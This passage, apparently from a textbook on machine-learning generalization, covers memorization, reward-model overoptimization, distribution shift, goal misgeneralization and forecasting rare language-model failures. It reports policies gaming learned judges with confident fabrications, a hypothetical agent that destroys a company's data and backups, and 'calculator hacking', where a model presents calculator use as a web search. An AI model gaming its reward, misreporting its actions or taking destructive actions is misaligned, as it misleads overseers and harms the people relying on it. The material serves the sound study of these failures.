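Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, explain why the average text is fairly safe. They trained models on random strings, which can only be memorized, and estimated that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens can store only about 0.002 bits per token. They predict that membership inference is unreliable for the average text in most modern language models.

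But models don't spread this capacity evenly. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) finds that repetition is one of the clearest predictors of memorization. Morris and colleagues object that producing a text doesn't prove a model memorized it, since a model can also complete sentences it has never seen. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) addresses this objection by comparing training texts with similar texts written after the training cutoff. Its measure is in effect a generalization gap, with exact reproduction as the score.

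Given the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia passages, the 32-billion-weight model OLMo 2 reproduced the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54% of training passages and an estimated 1.84% of new ones, so about a quarter of the apparent memorization came from the text being predictable. When the match had to cover the next 50 tokens instead of 10, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

Some documents are far above these averages. Cooper and colleagues found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, using a later novel by the same author as the comparison. They found almost no memorization of another book, *Killer Instinct*. Memorized text can be hard to extract. Only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. Hayes and colleagues likewise found that their model was unlikely to reproduce the texts that were easiest to identify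 as training data.

Removing duplicates and making fewer passes over the data both reduce memorization, but developers then get less use out of good text when it is scarce.

### Training against a learned judge

A reward model is a network that scores answers. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one, and then train a language model, called the policy, to produce answers with high scores. The reward model has its own generalization gap, which developers can measure on held-out pairs. But the harm can be much larger than that gap suggests, because training the policy changes which answers the reward model scores.

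The simplest form of optimization is to sample n answers and keep the one with the highest score from the reward model. Suppose the true quality of ordinary answers is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the reward model's score is the true quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. Suppose also that one answer in 1,000 is a confident fabrication that has a true quality of −3 but receives a score of 7.

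| Answers to choose from | Average score of the chosen answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 6.1 | −1.1 |

When the highest-scoring of ten answers is chosen, its score is about twice its true quality, because the winner tends to have an error that raises its score. When there are 1,000 answers to choose from, they usually include a fabrication, which then wins. Fabrications make up 0.1% of the original answers but 63% of the chosen ones. A held-out test on 1,000 random answers would contain about one fabrication, so the problem would barely affect the test's result.

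Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this pattern, using a "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained other reward models on its labels and optimized against those. The gold score first rose and then fell as optimization continued. For reinforcement learning, it followed the curve

R(d) = d·(α − β·ln d)

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained policy and the original one, and α and β depend on the reward model and its training data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train the policy directly on preferences, so removing the separate reward model doesn't remove the problem.

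The decline depends on whether optimization favours answers that the reward model overrates more than others. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly. In the example above, true quality would keep rising without the fabrications.

Newer kinds of judges have the same weakness. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained on medical questions was rewarded according to a list of grading criteria. Its score on a separate quality measure peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell to about 28%, while the training measure climbed to 72%. The test questions came from a different benchmark, so the result also reflects some distribution shift. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that reward models that reason before they judge did better than simpler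 ones on validation data. This advantage shrank and often reversed once a policy trained against them, so held-out accuracy is not a reliable way to choose a judge.

More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified model that the true gain can't exceed

σ·√(2·min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the policy's divergence from the original policy, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With M = 100,000 and p = 0.01, the logarithm is 7.6, so increasing K beyond 7.6 nats doesn't raise the limit.

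Experiments with a 70-billion-weight gold model tested how the best achievable gain depends on M, the number of comparisons, which ranged from 600 to 300,000. The gain grew roughly with √(ln M), although ln M fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), increasing M from 600 to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%. The experiments selected or reweighted existing answers and didn't train a policy, so they don't show how reinforcement learning would behave.

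Developers can also limit K, but they lose some real improvement if they stop before the peak. To find the peak, they need fresh labels on the policy's current answers, because the reward model's score keeps rising after it. In the example with 1,000 answers to choose from, people who checked 1,000 chosen answers would find about 630 fabrications. Adding those labels to the reward model's training data would correct this error, but the policy may then move towards other answers that the reward model overrates, so developers have to keep paying for new labels as training continues.

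## Why does a small gap say so little about new conditions?

The generalization gap concerns only P, the distribution the training sample came from. If people use the model on inputs from a different distribution Q, its risk there can be much higher even if the gap is small. How much higher depends on how Q differs from P and on what the model does with inputs that were rare or absent in training.

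### The shift term

Write R_P(f) for the expected risk on P, which earlier sections called R(f), and R_Q(f) for the expected risk on Q. Adding and subtracting R_P(f) gives

R_Q(f) − R̂(f) = [R_P(f) − R̂(f)] + [R_Q(f) − R_P(f)]

The first bracket is the generalization gap and the second is the shift term. The bounds, stability arguments and held-out sets in the earlier sections all concern the gap. More training data from P usually shrinks the gap but does not necessarily shrink the shift term, which compares two whole distributions.

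Suppose a phishing filter classifies every message correctly except those whose text is inside a picture, which it always gets wrong. Picture messages make up 0.1% of P, so the filter's expected risk on P is 0.001. Attackers then discover the weakness, and picture messages become 20% of the mail. The filter hasn't changed, but its risk on this new distribution is 0.20, so the shift term is 0.199.

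A held-out set of 10,000 messages from P would contain about ten picture messages. Ten errors give a 95% interval of 0.05% to 0.18% for the expected risk. That is a good estimate of the risk on P, but the risk on Q is more than 100 times as high.

Distributions can differ in several ways, and the remedies depend on which kind of shift has occurred.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
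|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How common each input is | The correct label for each input | Picture messages rise from 0.1% to 20% of the mail |
| Label shift | How common each label is | What inputs with a given label look like | Phishing rises from half of the mail to 90% |
| Concept shift | The correct label for some inputs | Possibly everything about the inputs | Attackers take over a supplier's account, and its usual invoices become phishing |

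Label shift is the easiest to deal with. If a filter misses 10% of phishing messages and flags 2% of ordinary ones, its error rate is 6% when half the mail is phishing and 9.2% when 90% is. Engineers can calculate the second figure from the two error rates on P. Real changes often mix all three kinds, and in reinforcement learning the rules of the environment can change as well.

### How large can the shift term be?

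The total-variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference in probability that they give to any set A of labeled inputs:

TV(P, Q) = max over A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

With the 0-1 loss, let A be the set of inputs that f gets wrong. Then R_P(f) = P(A) and R_Q(f) = Q(A), so

|R_Q(f) − R_P(f)| ≤ TV(P, Q)

If the loss always lies between 0 and Δ, the average losses under P and Q differ by at most Δ·TV(P, Q). The average loss is the area under the curve that shows the probability of a loss above t, for t from 0 to Δ. At each t, the probabilities under P and Q differ by at most TV(P, Q), and the range of t has length Δ.

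The picture-message filter attains this bound if the other messages keep the same proportions among themselves. Picture messages are then the only ones that become more common, so no set of messages differs more in probability between P and Q, and TV(P, Q) = 0.20 − 0.001 = 0.199. The shift term is also 0.199, so no bound that uses only the total-variation distance can be tighter.

For most models the bound is far too pessimistic, because it covers the worst case, in which the model errs exactly where Q has more probability than P. Suppose a hospital buys a new scanner that prints a small logo on every image. Images with the logo have probability 0 under P and 1 under Q, so the distance is 1 and the bound is vacuous, even for a network that ignores the logo.

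Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied the common situation in which labeled data are plentiful for P but scarce or missing for Q. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, restates one of their results for the predictor f with the lowest training loss in a class H:

R_Q(f) ≤ (lowest R_P in H) + 2c·√(VC(H)/n) + E_P|g_P(x) − g_Q(x)| + TV(inputs)

Here c is a constant, VC(H) is the VC dimension of H, and g_P and g_Q are the rules that give the correct labels under P and Q. The last term is the total-variation distance between the input distributions of P and Q. The term before it is the share of inputs whose correct label has changed, and estimating it requires labels from Q.

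Their best-known bound replaces the total-variation distance with a quantity D that counts only differences the class can pick up. For each pair of predictors in H, compare how often the two disagree on P with how often they disagree on Q, and let D be the largest difference for any pair. Let λ be the lowest value of R_P(h) + R_Q(h) that any single predictor h in H achieves. Then every f in H satisfies

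R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + D + λ

The proof takes three steps.

1. Let h* be the predictor that achieves λ. By the inequality used earlier to certify unmodified networks, R_Q(f) is at most R_Q(h*) plus the rate at which f and h* disagree on Q.
2. By the definition of D, their disagreement rate on Q is at most their disagreement rate on P plus D.
3. Wherever f and h* disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate on P is at most R_P(f) + R_P(h*). Adding everything up gives the bound.

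Engineers can estimate R_P(f) from held-out examples and D from unlabeled inputs, with a margin that depends on the VC dimension, but they can't estimate λ without labels from Q. Suppose attackers take over a supplier's email account and send invoices that look exactly like the real ones, which made up 15% of the mail before the takeover, as the fake ones do after it. The inputs haven't changed, so D is 0. But the correct label for the invoices has changed, so any filter must be wrong about them either before or after the takeover, and λ is at least 0.15. A filter that was perfect on P now has a risk of 15%, and engineers couldn't detect the problem by comparing unlabeled mail from the two periods.

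Anyone using the bound therefore has to assume that λ is small, meaning that some predictor in the class would do well on both distributions. D is also of little use for large networks, because it is close to 1 for any class rich enough to contain predictors that react to the scanner's logo, whether or not the trained network is one of them.

### Two predictors that no sample from P can separate

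A more general argument explains why every such bound needs information from outside P. It has four premises.

1. Training and testing use only examples from P.
2. If two predictors f and g give the same outputs except on a set A that has probability zero under P, they have the same training loss, the same held-out loss and the same gap.
3. On A, f and g can differ in any way.
4. Q can put any share of its probability on A.

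No measurement on P can therefore distinguish f from g, even with unlimited data, although one may be perfect on Q and the other always wrong. The argument also holds approximately for rare inputs. If A has a probability of one in a million, a sample of 100,000 examples has a 90% chance of containing no inputs from A.

Training on P aims to find the predictor with the lowest expected risk on P. *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (2022) proves that this predictor can be nearly perfect on P and still fail on another distribution Q, because it relies on a correlation that holds only on P.

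The usual reply is that the premises cover which predictors exist but not which ones training finds. As described earlier, training seems to favour simple functions, and a simple rule that fits P may well still hold outside it. Those who reply this way accept the conclusion about measurements on P but add an assumption about training, which experiments can test.

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization*, tested it with a small language model. The training texts were strings of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as "aaabbb". These strings follow two rules: they have as many a's as b's, and no a comes after a b. A prompt such as "abaa" breaks the second rule, so it never occurs under P, and the loss on P doesn't depend on how a model completes it. The researchers checked whether models given such prompts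 still produced strings with as many a's as b's.

They trained one model normally, one with extra examples that encouraged matching numbers on such prompts, and one with extra examples that discouraged it. All three reached the same minimal test loss but completed the unusual prompts very differently, as the argument from underdetermination predicts. The normally trained model made the numbers match on 43.7% of the prompts, up from zero before training. This supports the reply, since the loss did not reward matching, but the model still broke the rule more than half the time.

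They also proved a version of this result for prompts that are rare but possible. For a simplified kind of text, they take a model that can learn a new task from examples in its prompt and construct another that has almost the same loss but can't do this. In practice, models with similar losses can also differ in what they go on to learn. Wen and colleagues picked two saved versions of OLMo3, one that had done well on their small tests of generalization and one that had done badly, and gave both the same further training in mathematics. The first then scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and the second scored 29.8%.

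### Underspecification

Researchers have measured how much a model's performance under new conditions depends on chance, both in image classification and in medicine. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors with about the same held-out performance. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, then tested them on altered pictures and on ObjectNet, a set of pictures of familiar objects in unusual settings.

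| Test pictures | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet pictures | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Brightness changed | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Contrast changed | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

The seed hardly affected accuracy on ordinary pictures, but its effect on pixelated ones was about 24 times as large. Accuracy on ordinary pictures also gave little indication of which networks would do better on altered ones, so a developer who chose among the 50 networks by held-out accuracy would in effect be choosing at random.

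However, the average drop on pixelated pictures was 56 points, more than 20 times the spread between networks, so most of the failure was common to all of them. Training consistently produced networks that fit P but did badly on pixelated pictures. The reply therefore works only if training favors networks that suit the new conditions, not just if it favors some networks consistently.

D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation among ten networks trained to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. On the four types of camera in the training data, the networks' predicted probabilities were about equally reliable. On a fifth type, the networks differed markedly in this reliability and in their ability to tell diseased eyes from healthy ones. That test had only 287 images, but the small sample would not easily explain all the extra variation.

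### Shortcut learning

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label on P but not in the conditions people care about. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a network trained to tell cows from camels. If most cows in the training pictures stand on grass and most camels on sand, the network may learn to recognize the background instead of the animal. It would still do well on held-out pictures from the same source, because they have the same backgrounds.

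In some cases, even the best possible predictor on P uses the shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues describe a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks may reflect information that isn't in the picture, so a network that ignored them would do worse on P. But the marks would be missing if the network examined patients before a doctor did. More data from P wouldn't solve this, because the marks are informative on P.

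The cow example is more puzzling, since the animal's shape is enough to get every label right. The minimum-norm rule from the section on memorization shows how training can favour the background anyway. Suppose a linear classifier should output 1 for cows and −1 for camels. Its inputs are shape (+1 for a cow, −1 for a camel) and background (+2 for grass, −2 for sand). The weights (1, 0), which use only shape, fit all the training pictures. So do the weights (0.2, 0.4), whose sum of squares is 0.2 instead of 1. Gradient descent finds this second pair when it starts from zero. For a cow on sand, they give 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so the classifier calls it a camel. This error comes from the same preference for small weights that made a perfect fit harmless in the earlier example.

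*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) showed that a classifier can rely on the background to recognize cows even when the training data include some cows on sand. It identified two causes in linear classifiers. When few examples contradict the shortcut, a classifier that uses the background and corrects for those examples can have smaller weights than one that ignores the background. Gradient descent also quickly gives weight to any feature that usually agrees with the label, and can take a very long time to remove that weight.

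### Agents that keep their skills but pursue the wrong goal

In reinforcement learning, a shortcut can affect which goal an agent learns to pursue. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

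Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization for cases where an agent keeps its capabilities in a new environment but earns little reward because it acts as if it were pursuing a different goal. Their formal definition requires the agent's behaviour to fit the pursuit of some goal better than it fits an unguided mechanism. They consider goal misgeneralization more dangerous than a loss of skill, because a capable agent can use its abilities to bring about very bad outcomes, while an incapable one can only cause accidents.

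The same paper reports this pattern in other games. Agents trained to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Agents trained to reach a yellow line were given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, and went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Neither choice is wrong under the training reward, which doesn't specify whether colour or shape matters. In a third game, agents earned rewards for opening chests with keys. After training in mazes where keys were scarce, they collected every key before opening the remaining chests, even when they had more keys than they could use.

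Later studies repeated the coin result. In *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels where the coin's position varied, compared with 55.50% for a simple baseline agent. This small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava rather than from pursuing the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect coins wherever they were.

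Changing the training levels works because the argument above requires "go to the coin" and "go to the end" to earn the same rewards on P. They earn different rewards once some training levels have the coin away from the end. Langosco and colleagues found that randomizing the coin in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. In the cheese maze, however, the agent kept using location until the cheese's starting region was quite large. Developers also have to think of the right variation. The CoinRun levels already differed in layout and enemies, but this did not separate the two goals. A later section examines whether safety training in language models carries over to new situations.

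### When accuracy on P predicts accuracy on Q

Comparisons of many models provide the strongest evidence that the underdetermination argument is too pessimistic in practice. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) evaluated more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on P against its accuracy on Q, rescaling both axes to stretch differences near 0% and 100%. On many pairs of datasets, the models lay close to a straight line, so those that did better on P also did better on Q.

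The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation among 219 models on the ImageNet test set that Recht and colleagues rebuilt. It accounted for 98.4% on satellite pictures from later years, scored on the worst-performing region of the world. For animal photographs from new camera locations, it accounted for 88.1% among models pretrained on ImageNet and 53.6% among models trained from scratch. On a CIFAR-10 replication, old methods such as nearest neighbours followed the same line as deep networks, and neither more training data nor longer training moved models off it.

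Miller and colleagues' result seems to conflict with that of D'Amour and colleagues, but the two studies compared different models. D'Amour and colleagues' 50 copies had almost equal accuracy on P, so accuracy on P could not explain their differences on Q. Miller and colleagues' models ranged from poor to excellent. Their lines can be used to predict that an excellent model will beat a poor one on Q, but they don't explain differences between models that are equally good on P.

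Even when the line held, models were usually less accurate on Q than on P. Developers also need labeled examples from Q to find where the line runs. Without those examples, they can hope that improving a model on P will help on Q, but they can't tell how accurate it will be on Q.

Miller and colleagues found exceptions too. In one, Q consisted of tissue images from a new hospital, and models with 95% accuracy on P scored anywhere from about 50%, the level of guessing, to 95% on Q. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently, and some models apparently depended on those details. Averaging ten training runs of each model didn't remove the variation.

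*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) found that the line sloped downwards for coloured digits and satellite pictures when many training labels were wrong and networks fitted them all. Stopping training before the networks fitted the wrong labels restored the usual upward slope. Fitting noise can therefore harm accuracy more on Q than on P.

The choice of measure can also matter. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) measured perplexity, the exponential of cross-entropy, across saved versions of one model. On P, versions with lower perplexity tended to perform better on the task (correlation −0.94). On other data, the version with the best accuracy had one of the worst perplexities, which the paper links to greater confidence.

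Models with higher accuracy on P can have higher average accuracy on Q but lower accuracy on part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models to distinguish chest X-rays with a medical finding from those without one, then tested them on 71,433 X-rays from another hospital system. Over all the X-rays, the correlation between accuracy on P and accuracy on Q was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000, about three-quarters of the images, it was −0.60, so models that were better on P tended to be worse on that subset. Models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, and patients with an enlarged central chest region.

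The researchers found this subset by searching for a negative correlation, which can turn up by chance, so they tested it on models they had not used in the search. The correlation stayed positive in random subsets and was near zero for the X-rays that models most often got wrong, so difficult images alone don't explain the result. The size of such subsets varied widely. In a set of 3,929 pictures in different artistic styles, the largest such subset with a clear negative correlation had only 250.

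Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the upward lines partly reflect the choice of test data. A shortcut lowers accuracy on Q only if its relation to the label changes enough, and most of the popular benchmarks they examined seem to lack such a change. They recommend using data from before and after an event that altered these relations, such as a pandemic. The lines are still good evidence about mild shifts, but weaker evidence that a model will withstand an opponent who looks for inputs where it fails, as in the picture-message example.

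### The generalization gap and the extrapolation gap

Developers who choose training data may have to choose between a smaller gap and a smaller shift term. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned language models on mathematics problems of varying difficulty, measured by the length of the worked solution. For a fixed number of problems, performance rose and then fell as the problems got harder, and the best difficulty was higher when there were more problems.

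To find the reason, Liu and colleagues generated school-style problems whose difficulty they could set exactly by the number of arithmetic operations, and tested the models on problems with 2 to 20 operations. Models fine-tuned on easy problems improved on easy test problems but got worse on hard ones. Models fine-tuned on very hard problems with too little data got worse at every level, although their training loss had converged. They attribute the first failure to an extrapolation gap, their name for the shift term when the test problems are harder than the training problems, and the second to the ordinary generalization gap.

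In an invented example of how the best difficulty can change, the generalization gap is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training problems, so 16 times as much data divides the gap by four.

| Training problems | Extrapolation gap | Generalization gap, 1,000 problems | Total | Generalization gap, 16,000 problems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 points | 2 points | 22 points | 0.5 points | 20.5 points |
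| Medium | 10 points | 8 points | 18 points | 2 points | 12 points |
| Hard | 2 points | 20 points | 22 points | 5 points | 7 points |

The medium set gives the best result with 1,000 problems, and the hard set gives the best result with 16,000. A developer who chose the set with the smallest generalization gap would pick the easy set both times, and would get the worst result with 16,000 problems.

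Liu and colleagues support their explanation with a PAC-Bayes bound that adds the total-variation term:

average R_Q ≤ average R̂ + Δ·√((KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) + (5/2)·ln n + 8) / (2n − 1)) + Δ·TV(P, Q)

Here the prior π describes the model before fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that harder problems require larger changes to the model, which raises the KL term, but acknowledge that the bound doesn't imply this.

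The total-variation term explains less than they suggest. Their test problems were spread evenly over 19 difficulty levels, and in the controlled experiments each model trained on a single level. The total-variation distance between the training and test distributions is therefore 18/19, or about 0.95, whether the training problems have 6, 10 or 14 operations. The models' different results on hard test problems must come from how well skills carry over between levels, which the distance doesn't measure. The experiments are better evidence for the trade-off than the bound is.

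### What can be estimated

Labeled examples from Q give the most direct estimate of R_Q(f). If the examples did not influence the model, the bounds for a predictor fixed in advance apply to them as they do to examples from P. In the picture-message example, the model would make about 20 errors on 100 labeled messages from the new mail, which gives a 95% interval of 13% to 29% for the risk on Q. This sample is much more informative about the new conditions than 10,000 messages from P.

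Zhu and colleagues used this approach to test the compressed models from the section on bounds on subjects they weren't trained on. On general-knowledge questions, a model trained on mathematics had a guaranteed accuracy 25.9 points above the base model's measured accuracy. On mathematics, a model trained on database queries had a guaranteed accuracy 4 points below the base model's measured accuracy, although part of that difference is the bound's margin. Each guarantee covers only the distribution that supplied the new examples, so developers need new examples whenever conditions change again.

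If labels from Q are not available, engineers can sometimes reweight labeled examples from P. Under covariate shift,

R_Q(f) = E_P[w(x)·ℓ(f(x), y)], where w(x) = q(x)/p(x)

and p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of input x under P and Q. Picture messages get a weight of 0.20/0.001 = 200 and all others a weight of about 0.8, so the formula gives 0.001 × 200 = 0.20, the correct risk. To estimate the weights, engineers can train a classifier to tell unlabeled inputs from P and Q apart. If it saw equal numbers of both and gives an input probability s of coming from Q, the weight is s/(1 − s).

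Reweighting is imprecise when the weights are large. Among 10,000 held-out messages from P, about ten contain pictures, and each error on one of these adds 2 percentage points to the estimated risk on Q. Chance variation in the number of picture messages alone gives the estimate a margin of error of about 12 points, the same as for an estimate from 40 labeled messages from Q. If engineers know which kind of message has become more common, they can get a more precise estimate by measuring the error rate on that kind separately. Ten errors on ten picture messages put the error rate on that kind between 69% and 100%, and therefore the risk on Q between 14% and 20%.

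Reweighting fails for inputs that never occur under P, because there is nothing to reweight. It also fails under concept shift, because the labels from P are wrong for Q. In both cases the calculation can still produce a plausible number.

Engineers who don't know Q can instead state a set of possible distributions and calculate the highest risk over that set. Suppose they are confident that no kind of message will become more than 20 times as common as it is in P. In the worst case for the filter, picture messages become 20 times as common, and the risk is 2%. If the limit is 200 times, the worst-case risk is 20%. In general, with a limit of k times, the worst-case risk is the average loss on the 1/k of P where the model does worst.

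Another option is to allow any mixture of known groups, such as patients from different hospitals. The worst mixture consists entirely of the group with the highest risk, so the worst-case risk is that group's risk. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes benchmarks where the goal is good performance even on the worst subpopulation of the training distribution. These calculations need enough labeled examples from every group, and they don't cover distributions outside the stated set.

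Robust optimization trains a model to minimize this worst-case risk instead of the average risk. Changing the objective may not be enough for large networks, because a network that fits every training example has zero loss in every group. Its worst-case training loss is then also zero, even if it performs poorly on new examples. In that case, developers need regularization, early stopping or more data from the groups on which the model performs poorly.

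Other methods try to find features whose relation to the label stays the same across several training distributions. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine training algorithms on seven collections of datasets and found that carefully implemented empirical risk minimization matched the state of the art. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues argue that many of these benchmarks lack the kind of shift that would make shortcuts fail, so this result doesn't show that the specialised methods are useless.

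## Can a model with low average risk still be dangerous?

A model can have low average risk and still make a few disastrous errors, even when the distribution P never changes and the generalization gap is zero. A rare catastrophe adds little to the expected risk unless the loss function assigns it a very large value, and even then an ordinary test is unlikely to include one.

### What an average leaves out

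Two hypothetical AI agents maintain a company's servers. Agent A makes a harmless mistake in 2% of its tasks. Agent B makes one in 1% of its tasks, but in one task in 100,000 it destroys the company's data and the backups. Under the 0-1 loss, B's expected risk is 1.001%, about half of A's. If a harmless mistake costs $10 and losing the data costs $5 million, the expected cost per task is $0.20 for A and $50.10 for B.

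Weighting errors by their cost corrects the ranking, but the risk is still hard to measure. A test of 10,000 tasks has a 90% chance of including no data loss, in which case B's average cost is about $0.10. If the test includes one, the average jumps to about $500. The estimate is unbiased, but it is usually far too low and occasionally far too high. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of about $68,000 per task, because the margin is proportional to the range of possible costs.

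The training sample has the same weakness. If it contains no data loss, B's generalization gap is 0.001 percentage points in 0-1 loss and $50 in dollar loss. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) makes a similar point about language models. Training minimizes the average loss, so a model can have a low average loss and still produce very harmful outputs on a small set of rare inputs.

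### When a test finds no failures

The earlier bound for a predictor with no errors, ln(1/δ)/n, also applies to a model that passes n independent tests in a row. With δ = 0.05, it gives a 95% upper limit on the failure rate p:

p ≤ ln(1/0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a model passes n independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is at most about 3/n. A model with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing them all. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be 0.03%, which would mean 30,000 failures a day at 100 million uses a day. The same result is also consistent with a failure rate of zero.

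The rule also gives the number of tests needed to demonstrate a given failure rate. To show that a model fails less than once in a billion uses, developers would need three billion tests without a failure, which would take 95 years at one test per second. A model that fails exactly once in a billion uses would have only a 5% chance of passing them all. For a 95% chance, a model would need a true failure rate of about one in 58 billion.

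The tests must also be independent. If 10,000 test prompts are variations on 200 templates, and the model either passes or fails all variations of a template together, the effective sample size is 200 and the limit rises to 1.5%.

Language models sample their answers at random, so a prompt that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one the next time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests without any attempt to trick them. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the most cautious of the five, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

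Developers have started to run tests of this kind on realistic prompts. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last reply and had a new model write a new one. They used the rate of misbehaviour in the new replies to predict the rate after release. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, but the method can't measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

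Some predictions for more common behaviours were also far off. In "calculator hacking", a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live system, which a larger sample would not remove.

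### Forecasting failures that no test has found

A test that records only whether each answer failed discards information about near misses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses that information to forecast failures in a deployment much larger than the test. The method has four steps.

1. For each test prompt, measure the elicitation probability p, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour.
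2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed it.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of prompts expected in deployment.

Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives reasons to expect a straight line for many distributions. On such a line, −ln p for the worst prompt shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. The table shows a made-up example where the factor is 2.

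| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability that one prompt in this number exceeds | How we know it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

Sampling one answer to each of the 1,000 test prompts would almost certainly show no failure, yet the model would fail about one time in ten on the worst prompt in a deployment of 100,000. Many small probabilities can also add up. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

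Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and their base versions. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they extrapolated from 900 to 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some forecasts must have missed by much more. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

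Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other harmful answers. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers and searched them for a keyword. In three-quarters of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

The forecast fails if the trend stops being linear beyond the test data, or if deployment includes a rare kind of prompt missing from the test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives an example in which a language model must keep a password secret and 0.32% of prompts are especially effective attacks. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these, in which case the line is fitted only to milder prompts. A deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one.

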